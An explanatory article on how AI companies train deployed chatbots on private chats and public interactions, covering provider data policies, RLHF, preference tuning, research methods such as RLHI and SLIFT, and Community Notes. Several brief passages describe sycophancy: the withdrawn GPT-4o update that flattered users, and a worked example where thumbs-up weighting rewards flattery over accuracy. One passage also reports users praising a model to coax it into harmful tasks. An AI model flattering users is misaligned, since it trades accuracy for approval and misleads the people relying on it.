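# Training AI Models on Private Chats or Public Interactions

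## How a deployed model learns from its users, and what makes a channel public or private

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text before the public uses it. Once the model is in use, the company can also train it on what people type and how they react to the answers. Continual learning from users means updating a deployed model repeatedly with this data, usually in batches and sometimes within hours or days. The big consumer services all collect this data. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI.

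A deployed model can learn from its users through private or public channels. In a private channel, such as a one-to-one chat, only the user and the provider can see the exchange. In a public channel, such as a reply to a bot on a social network, third parties can see it and often join in. All users share one model with a single set of weights, so training it on one person's chat can change the answers strangers get. Some people think models should learn mainly from private chats, where users bring their real problems. Others prefer public interactions, where outsiders can watch and object. A third group thinks the shared model shouldn't be trained on either.

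### From the chat window to a new model

Suppose a tenant pastes a landlord's Portuguese letter into a chatbot and asks for an English translation. The translation gives the notice period as six days. The tenant replies that the letter gives sixty, the chatbot corrects itself, and the tenant clicks the thumbs-up.

The provider logs all of this, usually along with data beyond the text of the chat. The March 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists prompts, uploaded files, feedback, device details and interaction logs among the data Google collects. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps for up to three years any chat that a human reviewer has read, even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise.

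Next, the company has to filter out the conversations it has promised not to train on, then clean up the remaining text. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but doesn't name the steps. Anthropic describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data, and Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality content. The tenant's letter would be a hard case for any of these companies because, although the landlord's name is easy to find, a remark about the leaking roof above the bakery may identify the building just as well.

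A person or a program must then judge the answers. Google unlinks a subset of chats from users' accounts and sends them to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors. The reviewers mark answers that are poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses in training. A second model can do the same job far more cheaply, for instance by treating the tenant's correction as a sign that the first translation failed.

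A training run uses a large batch of judged examples to shift the model's weights slightly, so that answers like those judged good become more likely. The company tests the resulting candidate for accuracy and safety, and may also give it to a small share of users to compare their reactions with reactions to the old model. If the company releases whichever candidate earns more thumbs-ups, users have shaped the shared model even if none of their chats went into training.

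Once released, the new weights replace the old ones for everyone. People talk to the changed model, perhaps a little differently than before, and their chats become data for the next round of training, creating a feedback loop. The loop's speed varies, and companies rarely give figures. Meta, for example, describes adding new data "on a rolling, ongoing basis", which doesn't specify how often it retrains its models.

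### What counts as feedback, and how training uses it

The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a deliberate rating, as is a choice between two answers that the chatbot shows side by side. The message about sixty days is implicit feedback, because the tenant only wanted a correct translation but also revealed a judgement of the first one. Implicit feedback requires no extra click, so nearly every conversation contains some. A correction is also more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because it locates the mistake. But implicit feedback is harder to interpret. For example, a user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. On a social network, bystanders supply signals too. X includes engagement and reposts in the data it may pass to xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, for training.

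Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns judgements of this kind into training in two stages. First the company trains a separate reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has marked one of the two as better. The reward model gives each answer *A* a score *r(A)*, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits people's choices as closely as possible:

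P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the sixty-day translation scores 2 and the six-day one scores 0, the formula gives about an 88 per cent chance that a person prefers the sixty-day translation, which is correct. Equal scores would give 50 per cent. In the second stage, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model gives each a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Where the reward model is wrong, this would favour any odd text that happens to score well, so a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot limits the damage.

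*It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input* (Willison, 2023) quotes OpenAI's 2022 description of an early use of RLHF. Customers had submitted prompts to an early model through a test page called the Playground. OpenAI's annotators removed personal details from the prompts. Paid labelers, rather than the customers, wrote good answers to the prompts and ranked several answers from the company's models. OpenAI then used the written answers and the rankings to adjust GPT-3, its main language model at the time.

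Direct preference tuning uses the same pairs to adjust the chatbot itself, without a reward model, which makes it simpler to run. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers, relative to the gap before tuning. But both answers in a pair must respond to the same request, and the tenant's chat does not quite supply such a pair, because the chatbot wrote its second translation after receiving the correction. Someone would have to attach the corrected translation to the original request to make a usable example.

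### The conversation, the memory and the weights

Users often say a chatbot has "learned" something when the shared model has not changed. After the tenant's correction, the chatbot uses sixty days for the rest of the chat because the message is in its context, the text it processes each time it writes a reply. A new chat does not include that message. Google uses up to the last 24 hours of a temporary chat as context and stores the chat for 72 hours.

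A memory feature lasts longer because the provider stores notes or past chats, which the assistant uses for that one user. Gemini's version uses saved chats to generate what Google describes as personalised insights, which may include sensitive matters. Users can delete a past chat to stop Gemini from using it this way.

A model's weights do not store a chat as a separate entry that can be deleted. Anthropic says that if a user turns off the training setting, it does not use their new or stored chats in future training, but it does not remove their data from models it has already trained or from training already under way.

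Companies differ in how they link the controls for memory and training. X offers separate switches for training and personalisation. OpenAI's Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of both memory and training. Google links the two, because Gemini's memory draws on activity saved by the Keep Activity setting, which users also turn off to refuse training. Gemini users therefore have no obvious way to let the assistant remember future chats without also allowing training on them. Turning off Keep Activity also disconnects Gemini from some other services, including email and documents in Google Workspace.

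### Four questions inside "public" and "private"

Whether a channel is private or public depends on who can see the exchange. In ordinary speech, however, the two words also cover at least three other questions: who can take part, who can tell which person is speaking, and what anyone may do with the data afterwards. Channels are public in one sense and private in another more often than one would expect, and different worries depend on different senses. For example, whether strangers can steer a model depends heavily on who can take part, while embarrassment depends on who can see the exchange and identify the speaker.

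Nobody else can take part in the tenant's one-to-one chat, and only the tenant and the provider can see it. The provider may include contractors, as it does at Google. Unlinking the chat from the tenant's account may not hide the tenant's identity, because the text itself can reveal it. Here the text also names a landlord, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything. Providers can use chats for purposes other than training. Since December 2025, Facebook's policy has covered using conversations with its AI to personalise advertising (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

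If the tenant sends a friend a link to the chat, nobody new takes part, but more people may be able to read it, perhaps without the tenant noticing. In 2025, shared Grok conversations turned up in Google searches because each had become a web page with its own address (Fortune, 2025). Marketers were already discussing whether to script such chats around their own products to influence search results. In its user guide, xAI (2025) warns that search engines may index a link the user posts publicly, and the company lets users revoke links. However, opting out of training with one provider does not bind another company that collects pages from the open web. Links can also let new people take part. For example, anyone with the public link to an app made in Gemini's Canvas feature can view and edit the app's saved data.

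A thumbs-down changes how the company may use a chat without changing who outside the company can see it. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If a Google user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google may collect the last 24 hours of chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out a rule similar to OpenAI's, under which the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID, and may train on it. So a tenant who only wanted to report a wrong number in an answer may also let the company train on the letter.

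A bot's reply on a social network is the clearest example of a public channel. Anyone on X can read a public exchange with Grok, and others can usually add to it. But the person who asked may be using a pseudonym, which can make them less identifiable to readers than a paying chatbot subscriber is to the company that bills them. X users can also make their accounts private later, which keeps their posts out of Grok's training.

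The last case is a one-to-one chat whose user has agreed to publication, as testers of Meta's 2022 research chatbot BlenderBot 3 could do. Anyone can read the published chat, but nobody else could interrupt, correct or encourage the user while it was being written. Like a chat shared by link, it starts out private and becomes public afterwards. The agreement can be very broad. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, in force since October 27, 2026 (SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI), people who use Grok's own app and website grant the company a perpetual right to publish what they type and to "display in public forums" any of it. This permission is not evidence that the company publishes chats, and probably few users realise they have given it.

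### What the companies say they train on

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford found that six leading US developers all appear to train on users' chats by default. Judging by their own statements, the companies differ mainly in the exceptions they make and in whether they own a social network.

| Service | Channel | Personal accounts | What stays out | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
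| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | Private | Training unless the user opts out | Temporary Chat | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Private | Training if the user's setting allows it | Incognito chats; raw content from connected services | Separate commercial rules |
| Gemini (Google) | Private | Training if Keep Activity is on | Temporary chats; voice and video recordings, unless the user allows them | Separate terms may apply |
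| Meta AI (Meta) | Private and public | Training on conversations with its AI and on public Facebook and Instagram posts | No exclusion listed | No separate rule given |
| Grok app and website (SpaceXSI) | Private | Logged-in users choose; logged-out users grant full training rights where the law permits | Private Chat | Separate enterprise terms |
| Grok on X (X) | Private and public | Training on public posts, engagement data and Grok chats unless the user opts out | Posts from private accounts | No separate rule given |

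A company can describe training as the user's choice while leaving it on by default. Anthropic writes that it trains on chats if the user chooses to allow it, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* describes a signup screen with the option already switched on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's change that year as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Google's current notice explains what Keep Activity does without giving its default. In Google's March 2025 notice, the same setting, under an older name, was on for users aged 18 or over. SpaceXSI likewise tells logged-in users that they can choose, but not what the default is. The default is clearer for Grok on X. According to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), X was still using US users' posts and Grok chats for training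 in June 2026 unless they objected.

Business customers mostly get the opposite default, as with OpenAI's rule in the table. Google does not train on Gemini data from company-managed Workspace accounts by default, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*, and xAI excludes content from business and enterprise customers, according to its guide. Anthropic may train on commercial chats when a customer sends feedback or otherwise permits it. The private chats these companies learn from therefore come disproportionately from individuals on consumer plans rather than from people covered by an employer's contract.

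Location affects whether users can refuse training most at Meta. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that in November 2024 only users in Brazil and Europe could refuse, though Meta said it would not use deleted posts or deleted AI chats in future training. Meta's current description of its training data mentions no opt-out. When Meta extended training to the European Union, it promised in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that people there could object to the use of their public data, and it used public posts only from adults.

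Agents, assistants that act for a user inside email and other accounts, have since complicated matters because they collect what other people wrote. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports that in November 2026 X suspended training on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The regulator's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), dated December 4, describes wider talks with technology companies. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* reports that unnamed companies have now committed not to train on private communications in Europe. The examples given are email and direct messages. They do not include chats with an assistant, and it is unclear what happens when someone pastes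 an email into one.

### What the companies leave out

Opting out does not prevent every use of a user's data. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company may still use it to train the models that enforce its rules. Google's activity settings do not stop the company from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services. X says that a model already in service may still learn from ordinary use after a user has opted out. "Learn" here could refer to context, personalisation or changes in weights, which are very different things for a user to have agreed to.

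The companies also tell users little about the form in which a chat enters training. It could serve as a question for labelers to answer, as in OpenAI's 2022 account, or as raw text for the model to imitate. Willison thought that in the first case labelers would see someone's private words, but the model would be unlikely to repeat them later. In the second case, the model would be trained to predict the text of the tenant's letter itself. In 2023 Willison could not establish which way OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI does not specify this in its current explanation to users.

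The five companies also don't disclose in their notices to users how much user data counts relative to everything else. Meta mentions trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words, pieces of images, or milliseconds of video) and lists its sources without giving their shares. Google refers to "a subset of chats" without giving a number. Even knowing what share of the data comes from users would not be enough to determine how much it counts, because training usually adds together several reward signals, each multiplied by a weight.

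Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan, and the model could give a blunt, accurate answer or a flattering one. In this invented example, expert reviewers score the blunt answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a second model that predicts thumbs-ups scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups have weight *w* and the experts' scores have weight 1 − *w*, the blunt answer's total score is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Someone who knows only that a company "uses feedback" cannot tell whether the weight it gives thumbs-ups is above that threshold.

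## The case for learning from private conversations

People who want models to learn from private chats argue that users know things a hired rater does not. For example, a tenant who has a landlord's letter open and needs the right date would notice at once if a model's translation gave the wrong notice period. A rater working through a long list of translations could easily miss the error.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They object that today's training data mostly captures annotators' opinions about isolated questions, and that the supply grows only as fast as the labelling budget. Users, by contrast, bring their own tasks, change their minds over time and explain in words what went wrong. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) say that providers typically discard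 this information, which they call a missed opportunity. Providers may discard less of it now that the big consumer services train on chats.

### What the chats contain

Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 per cent of messages opened a conversation and 40 per cent asked for something new. Another 27 per cent tried the same task again with a correction or extra detail. Only about 1 per cent expressed thanks or praise. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of messages were repeat attempts with feedback. The average conversation has only about two and a half turns, so the long exchanges that supporters value most are a minority, but on a large service they still add up to an enormous amount of data.

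Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and also found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They compared WildChat with LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test models against each other. The WildChat conversations were longer, had more complex instructions and were closer to people's real needs. But WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their logs. They chatted one to one but knew that others might read their conversations, and they probably left out their most personal problems, so chats that users believe to be private may differ.

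Raters would find some of the follow-ups hard to anticipate. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". A rater who saw only the request would not have guessed that the user meant the number as a minimum. Users also want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60 per cent preferred expert-level answers and 24 per cent wanted answers a beginner could follow. Fifty per cent liked long answers and 36 per cent short ones. A panel of raters tends to choose one level and length for everybody.

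Providers give more practical reasons. In its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic told users that their chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected its detectors of harmful content to flag fewer harmless conversations. The second benefit seems plausible because harmless chats that look alarming are hard to invent. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic also said that real interactions show which answers people find most helpful and accurate. The company published no measurements with the announcement. Any benefit also has to outweigh the risk that a model repeats parts of a chat to strangers.

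### How RLHI turns a follow-up into training data

Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. Its two versions are User-Guided Rewrites, which learns from complaints and corrections, and User-Based Rewards, which learns from requests that drew no reaction.

In one WildChat conversation, a user asks for 20 summer-camp themes, reads the list and then writes "give me 20 more make them creative". User-Guided Rewrites classifies this message as a new attempt with feedback. The model in training, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then revises the original list using this feedback. A reward model scores both lists, and the method discards the example if the revision scores lower. Other filters remove examples in which the request seems badly written. If the example passes, the first request is paired with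 both lists, with the revised list labeled as the better answer and the original as the worse one. This step was missing in the tenant's case.

The user's long-term history enters through a "persona", a summary of up to five points about how the person likes to receive answers. A language model writes it from the user's past messages. Direct preference tuning then raises this quantity for each pair:

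log σ( β × [ log( π(better | x, p) / π₀(better | x, p) ) − log( π(worse | x, p) / π₀(worse | x, p) ) ] )

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *p* is the persona. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training reacts to each pair. Because *p* appears in every term, the model learns to give statistics to people whose persona mentions that they like statistics, but not necessarily to everyone else. The shared weights learn how to use a persona, but the persona itself is kept outside them, much as it would be with a memory feature.

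User-Based Rewards doesn't need a follow-up message from the user. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model, which is also given the user's persona, scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to them. Each complaint in the training data is therefore about ChatGPT's answer, but the method uses it to correct a Llama answer that the user never saw. Some complaints would fit both answers and others would not, which is another reason the filters matter.

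### How much RLHI won by

For the main test, Jin and colleagues took 100 WildChat users with long histories and held back each person's last five conversations. OpenAI's o3 model then stood in for the user and chose between a trained model's reply and ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won. The last column gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general instruction-following test that involves no user history.

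| Training | Overall | Personalisation | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 38.2 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the user's follow-up | 46.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 52.0 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9 | 52.7 | 77.0 |
| User-Based Rewards | 51.3 | 61.0 | 77.9 |

User-Guided Rewrites improved on the untrained model by 19.5 points overall. But a version that rewrote answers without seeing the follow-up gained 13.8 points, so the follow-up accounts for only 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the follow-up added half a point and the persona about one. Users' reactions thus helped the model suit individuals much more than they improved its answers to strangers, and a shared model mostly answers strangers. However, the versions that RLHI beat also learned from real users' requests, so private chats supplied good questions even where the method ignored what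 people said next.

Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI versions to Llama without RLHI training in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons, but Jin and colleagues report no human comparison with the versions that ignored follow-ups or personas. The researchers also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but with simulated users who only pointed out faulty steps in 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems.

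Filtering mattered most. User-Guided Rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Variety helped too, since data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from ten heavy users.

RLHI used a fixed set of logged chats. In a live loop, people would talk to the updated model and their reactions would shape the next update. Jin and colleagues expect such a loop to bring major gains but did not test one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs one on its users' coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. They argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and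 dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor reports a larger effect for its autocomplete model, which made 21 per cent fewer suggestions after similar training, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

These figures are good evidence that a live feedback loop can improve what it measures. But feedback on code is more reliable than feedback on most conversation, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually seen whether it works. Someone who likes a piece of medical or legal advice may have no way to tell whether it is right, and OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users.

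### Whether a model could find the same mistakes alone

A company gains little by reading users' complaints if a better model can spot its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that complaints add little. They had a stronger model redo answers that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint and once without it. On the LMSYS chats, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19 per cent of the time, or 48 per cent when the reward model could also read the complaint. Training on the content of complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

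Praise was also an unreliable guide. Some LMSYS users praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks. In one experiment in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), 80 per cent of the lessons an agent learned were failures that simulated customers had thanked it for.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, published in September, reply that the feedback is useful and the judges miss it. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant four kinds of error in them: swapping a cause with its effect, dropping a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a logical condition. This gave 2,000 answers with known errors. Two models, one of which had planted the errors, then tried to repair each answer with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it.

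The larger reviser, Gemini-3-Flash, repaired 86.3 per cent of the answers on its own and 95.6 per cent with the explanation. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, repaired under half on its own and about 80 per cent with the explanation. Telling the models only that something was wrong added about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen.

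Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint. When a stronger model was asked which of the two revisions was better, it picked the successful one in 34 per cent of Gemini's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen's. They attribute its errors partly to a tendency to choose changes in style over changes in substance. Liu and colleagues' 19 per cent figure may therefore reflect a weakness in the reward model as much as in the complaints.

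The planted errors make a convincing test because the right repair is known. The real complaints are weaker evidence because the automatic check was whether a revision did what the user wanted, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators also agreed with that check only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only the revisions and did not train a model on them.

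Their results still suggest that feedback about what users want will keep its value as models improve. Gemini could repair most planted errors without help, and stronger models will presumably repair more, but a model can't learn by checking its work that someone who asked for a 2,000-word essay wanted at least 2,000 words.

### Which corrections should reach everyone

That kind of private information creates a different problem for a shared model, because one user's correction may be wrong for others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. When they had a model sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9 per cent as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these classifications.

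The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose makes no such distinction. It compares how likely the model finds each word of its answer before and after reading the user's next message:

learning signal for a word = log( P(word | request, next message) / P(word | request) )

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects to the extra words. With the objection in its context, the model assigns those words a lower probability, so training discourages them. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on unselected conversations raised the score to 50.7 but lowered the model's score on hard maths and coding questions from 14.0 to 13.4. They warn that the method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation.

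In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues tried the same method on other WildChat data, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 41.8. Their own method, SLIFT, splits each follow-up into separate points and classifies each one by where its lesson should apply. A point is a Fix if every answer that fully satisfies the original request must meet it, and a Spec, or optional refinement, if only some of those answers would. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is a Null, and the model learns nothing from it.

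Suppose the tenant had replied, "It's sixty days, not six. Put the dates in bold. And can I appeal?" Every correct translation of that letter must give sixty days, so the correction is a Fix. Training on it should make the model more careful with numbers for everyone. A translation without bold dates is still correct, so the request for bold is a Spec. If bold dates became the default, other users would get them in their letters and contracts because one tenant liked them. The question about an appeal is a new request, so it counts as a Null.

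SLIFT separates the two kinds of lesson by training two small sets of extra weights. The Generalist learns Fixes through a version of the word-by-word comparison above that includes only the Fixes, and it writes the first answer. The Specialist learns from Specs, reads the request and the first answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. It might suggest bold dates to someone who mentions copying deadlines into a calendar, but it would have no reason to for a plain translation request. It has no record of who is asking, so the tenant would have to repeat the preference next time or rely on a memory feature.

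Li and colleagues trained models on 15,000 examples of real feedback. For Qwen3-8B, SLIFT classed 19 per cent of the points as Fixes, 43 per cent as Specs and 38 per cent as Nulls, so only about a fifth could change the default answer. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 44.5 to 47.7, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, rose from 82.6 to 86.4. Its general knowledge score barely changed. Three standard training methods each lowered the model's scores on every test. When Li and colleagues also taught the Generalist the Specs, it scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval and 82.9 on IFEval, only slightly higher than the untrained model. A second model lost less from the same change and still scored higher than its untrained version.

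This is a good answer to the objection about other users, but it depends on sorting the feedback correctly. A separate model checked 500 of the Fixes from real chats, agreed with 84 per cent and classified 44 of the 500 as optional preferences. The same model rated 50 per cent of users' first reactions in real chats as fully usable, compared with 97 per cent in simulated chats. Li and colleagues tested repeated updating only once, over two rounds with simulated users, so the steady improvement they found may not carry over to real users.

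Sorting can also throw away good corrections. SLIFT uses the original model to decide what counts as a Fix, with instructions to choose Null in unclear cases. Yet Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worst at recognising the repairs they could not have made alone, which are the ones most worth learning from users. RLHI's reward-model filter may have the same weakness. Li and colleagues used a language model to check 500 Nulls from real chats. It flagged only 29 as possible missed Fixes, but it may have missed the same Fixes the original model missed.

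## The case for learning from public interactions

When a company sorts the feedback in private chats, outsiders cannot check whether it discards good corrections or turns one person's taste into everyone's default. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticizes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing only high-level information about how people use their models, and gives this as the reason researchers began collecting conversations themselves.

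The leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves. In *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), Don-Yehiya and colleagues make the general case for a shared pool that many model makers could use. They look to open-source software and citizen science for ways to sustain it. People would give feedback to specialised models that they find useful, and that feedback would also go into the pool.

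Supporters of public channels make four claims: outsiders can check what a model learned from, people know that others may read what they write, bystanders can correct false answers, and researchers can reuse the data. Some of these claims can be true when others are not. For example, researchers can reuse a chat that was published after it ended, even though bystanders had no chance to correct it.

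### Checking what shaped the model

*Data Flywheels and Public AI* (Vincent, 2025) describes software for keeping a public record of what users contribute. In the chapter *The OpenWebUI Action MVP*, a user finishes a chat and clicks a button to share it. The site previews exactly what it will publish, and the user chooses a licence and a name, which can be a pseudonym or "anonymous". The software then submits the chat to a public dataset as a pull request, a proposed addition that anyone can inspect. Automated checks look for email addresses, phone numbers and payment details. Reviewers can ask for edits, accept the chat or reject it, and their discussion stays attached to it. The developers dropped an earlier version that held contributions in a private folder and processed them in batches, because contributors couldn't see what had happened to their chats.

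If a model had learned the tenant's correction from a public chat, any Portuguese speaker could look up the letter and confirm that it gives sixty days. Someone who noticed that the model had started putting dates in bold could search for the chats that might have taught it to do so.

However, people who can see the data can't necessarily see how a model was trained on it, and X's Community Notes shows how large that gap can be. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm that decides which notes to show. Since September 2025, outsiders have also been able to run AI programs that propose notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, which their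 own team at Community Notes runs. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data.

The team has released the Community Writer's software, including the prompts for the writing models and the training code for the small models that choose posts and delete weak notes. Outsiders can read the kind of ratings that CN Grok learned from, but they would need Grok's weights to repeat the training. They also can't tell from the ratings alone how much each one counted in training.

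Frequent updates make an audit even harder. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that outside evaluators test a fixed model, and that their results hold until the next update. Community Notes releases data on the outcome of notes after 48 hours. With the same delay, a model updated every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes is, could go through nine more updates before outsiders saw the data behind the first.

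Openness lets outsiders run their own tests under the platform's rules. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, entered their own AI note writer. Raters found 13 per cent of its notes helpful, a higher rate than 85 per cent of human writers achieved. Human notes as a whole still did better, presumably because the most successful people write many of them. Outsiders could not run a comparable test on the feedback inside ChatGPT or Claude.

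### Knowing that others may read

Someone who posts a question to Grok on X expects strangers to read it. Training on the exchange therefore intrudes less on their privacy than training on a chat they thought only the provider could see. People who contribute publicly can also earn a reputation. Vincent's software offers each contributor a stable pseudonym, so reviewers can recognise people whose earlier contributions were good.

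People might also behave better when they expect readers. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected chats that users had shared by public link. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 per cent of the users' messages as toxic, compared with 6.05 per cent in WildChat. But this is weak evidence of better behaviour, because people usually decide to share a chat after it is over. They may be just as rude as everyone else but not share their rude chats.

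The main objection is that people change what they say when they know they have an audience. Yan and colleagues make this criticism of earlier collections, whose participants knew that researchers would read their chats. Sharing chats afterwards avoids this problem, but the collection then contains only what people were willing to show. The tenant might remove the landlord's name before posting the letter, which would do little harm to the training data. It would do more harm if the tenant were too embarrassed to post the letter at all, because no one can correct for a question they don't know is missing.

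Some people may also avoid asking in public because they don't want others to see them relying on AI. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) suggest this as one possible reason why 76.8 per cent of the people in their data asked Grok only one question on X, along with one-time experiments and limited awareness that Grok was available. Their data was a random sample of Grok's replies, so some of these people were probably regular users whose other questions the sample missed.

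### Corrections from bystanders

A mistake in a private chat will probably go uncorrected if neither the user nor the model catches it. If the tenant had also misread the letter as giving six days, nobody would have objected, and a thumbs-up would have trained the model to repeat the error. In a public thread, another Portuguese speaker could point out the error, and the company could train the model on the correction.

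Bystanders can be wrong too, or may simply upvote their own side. Community Notes deals with this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its algorithm fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The number f_u represents the rater's viewpoint, and f_n represents how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. Any approval that these terms don't explain goes into i_n, the note's helpfulness score.

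Suppose nine of ten raters lean one way (f_u = 1), the tenth leans the other (f_u = −1), and μ and i_u are zero. A partisan note with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.4 gets a predicted rating of 0.9 from each of the nine and 0.1 from the tenth, for an average of 0.82. A more neutral note with i_n = 0.7 and f_n = 0.05 gets 0.75 from each of the nine and 0.65 from the tenth, for an average of 0.74. The neutral note has the higher helpfulness score despite its lower average.

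Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using this score to train models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Ordinary RLHF often learns from the preferences of a small group of labelers. In their version, a reward model would predict how several different kinds of people would rate a new note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score to use as the reward, so a note that pleased only the largest group would earn little.

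CN Grok, a model trained on public ratings, has since been put to use on X as part of the Community Writer program. In June 2026, the program proposed 41 per cent of the site's notes and wrote 52 per cent of those that raters found helpful, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. CN Grok's training is only one possible reason for these results. The program also predicts which posts will attract a helpful note, writes several drafts, filters them and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing methods is limited, and their overall figures don't show how much the training contributed.

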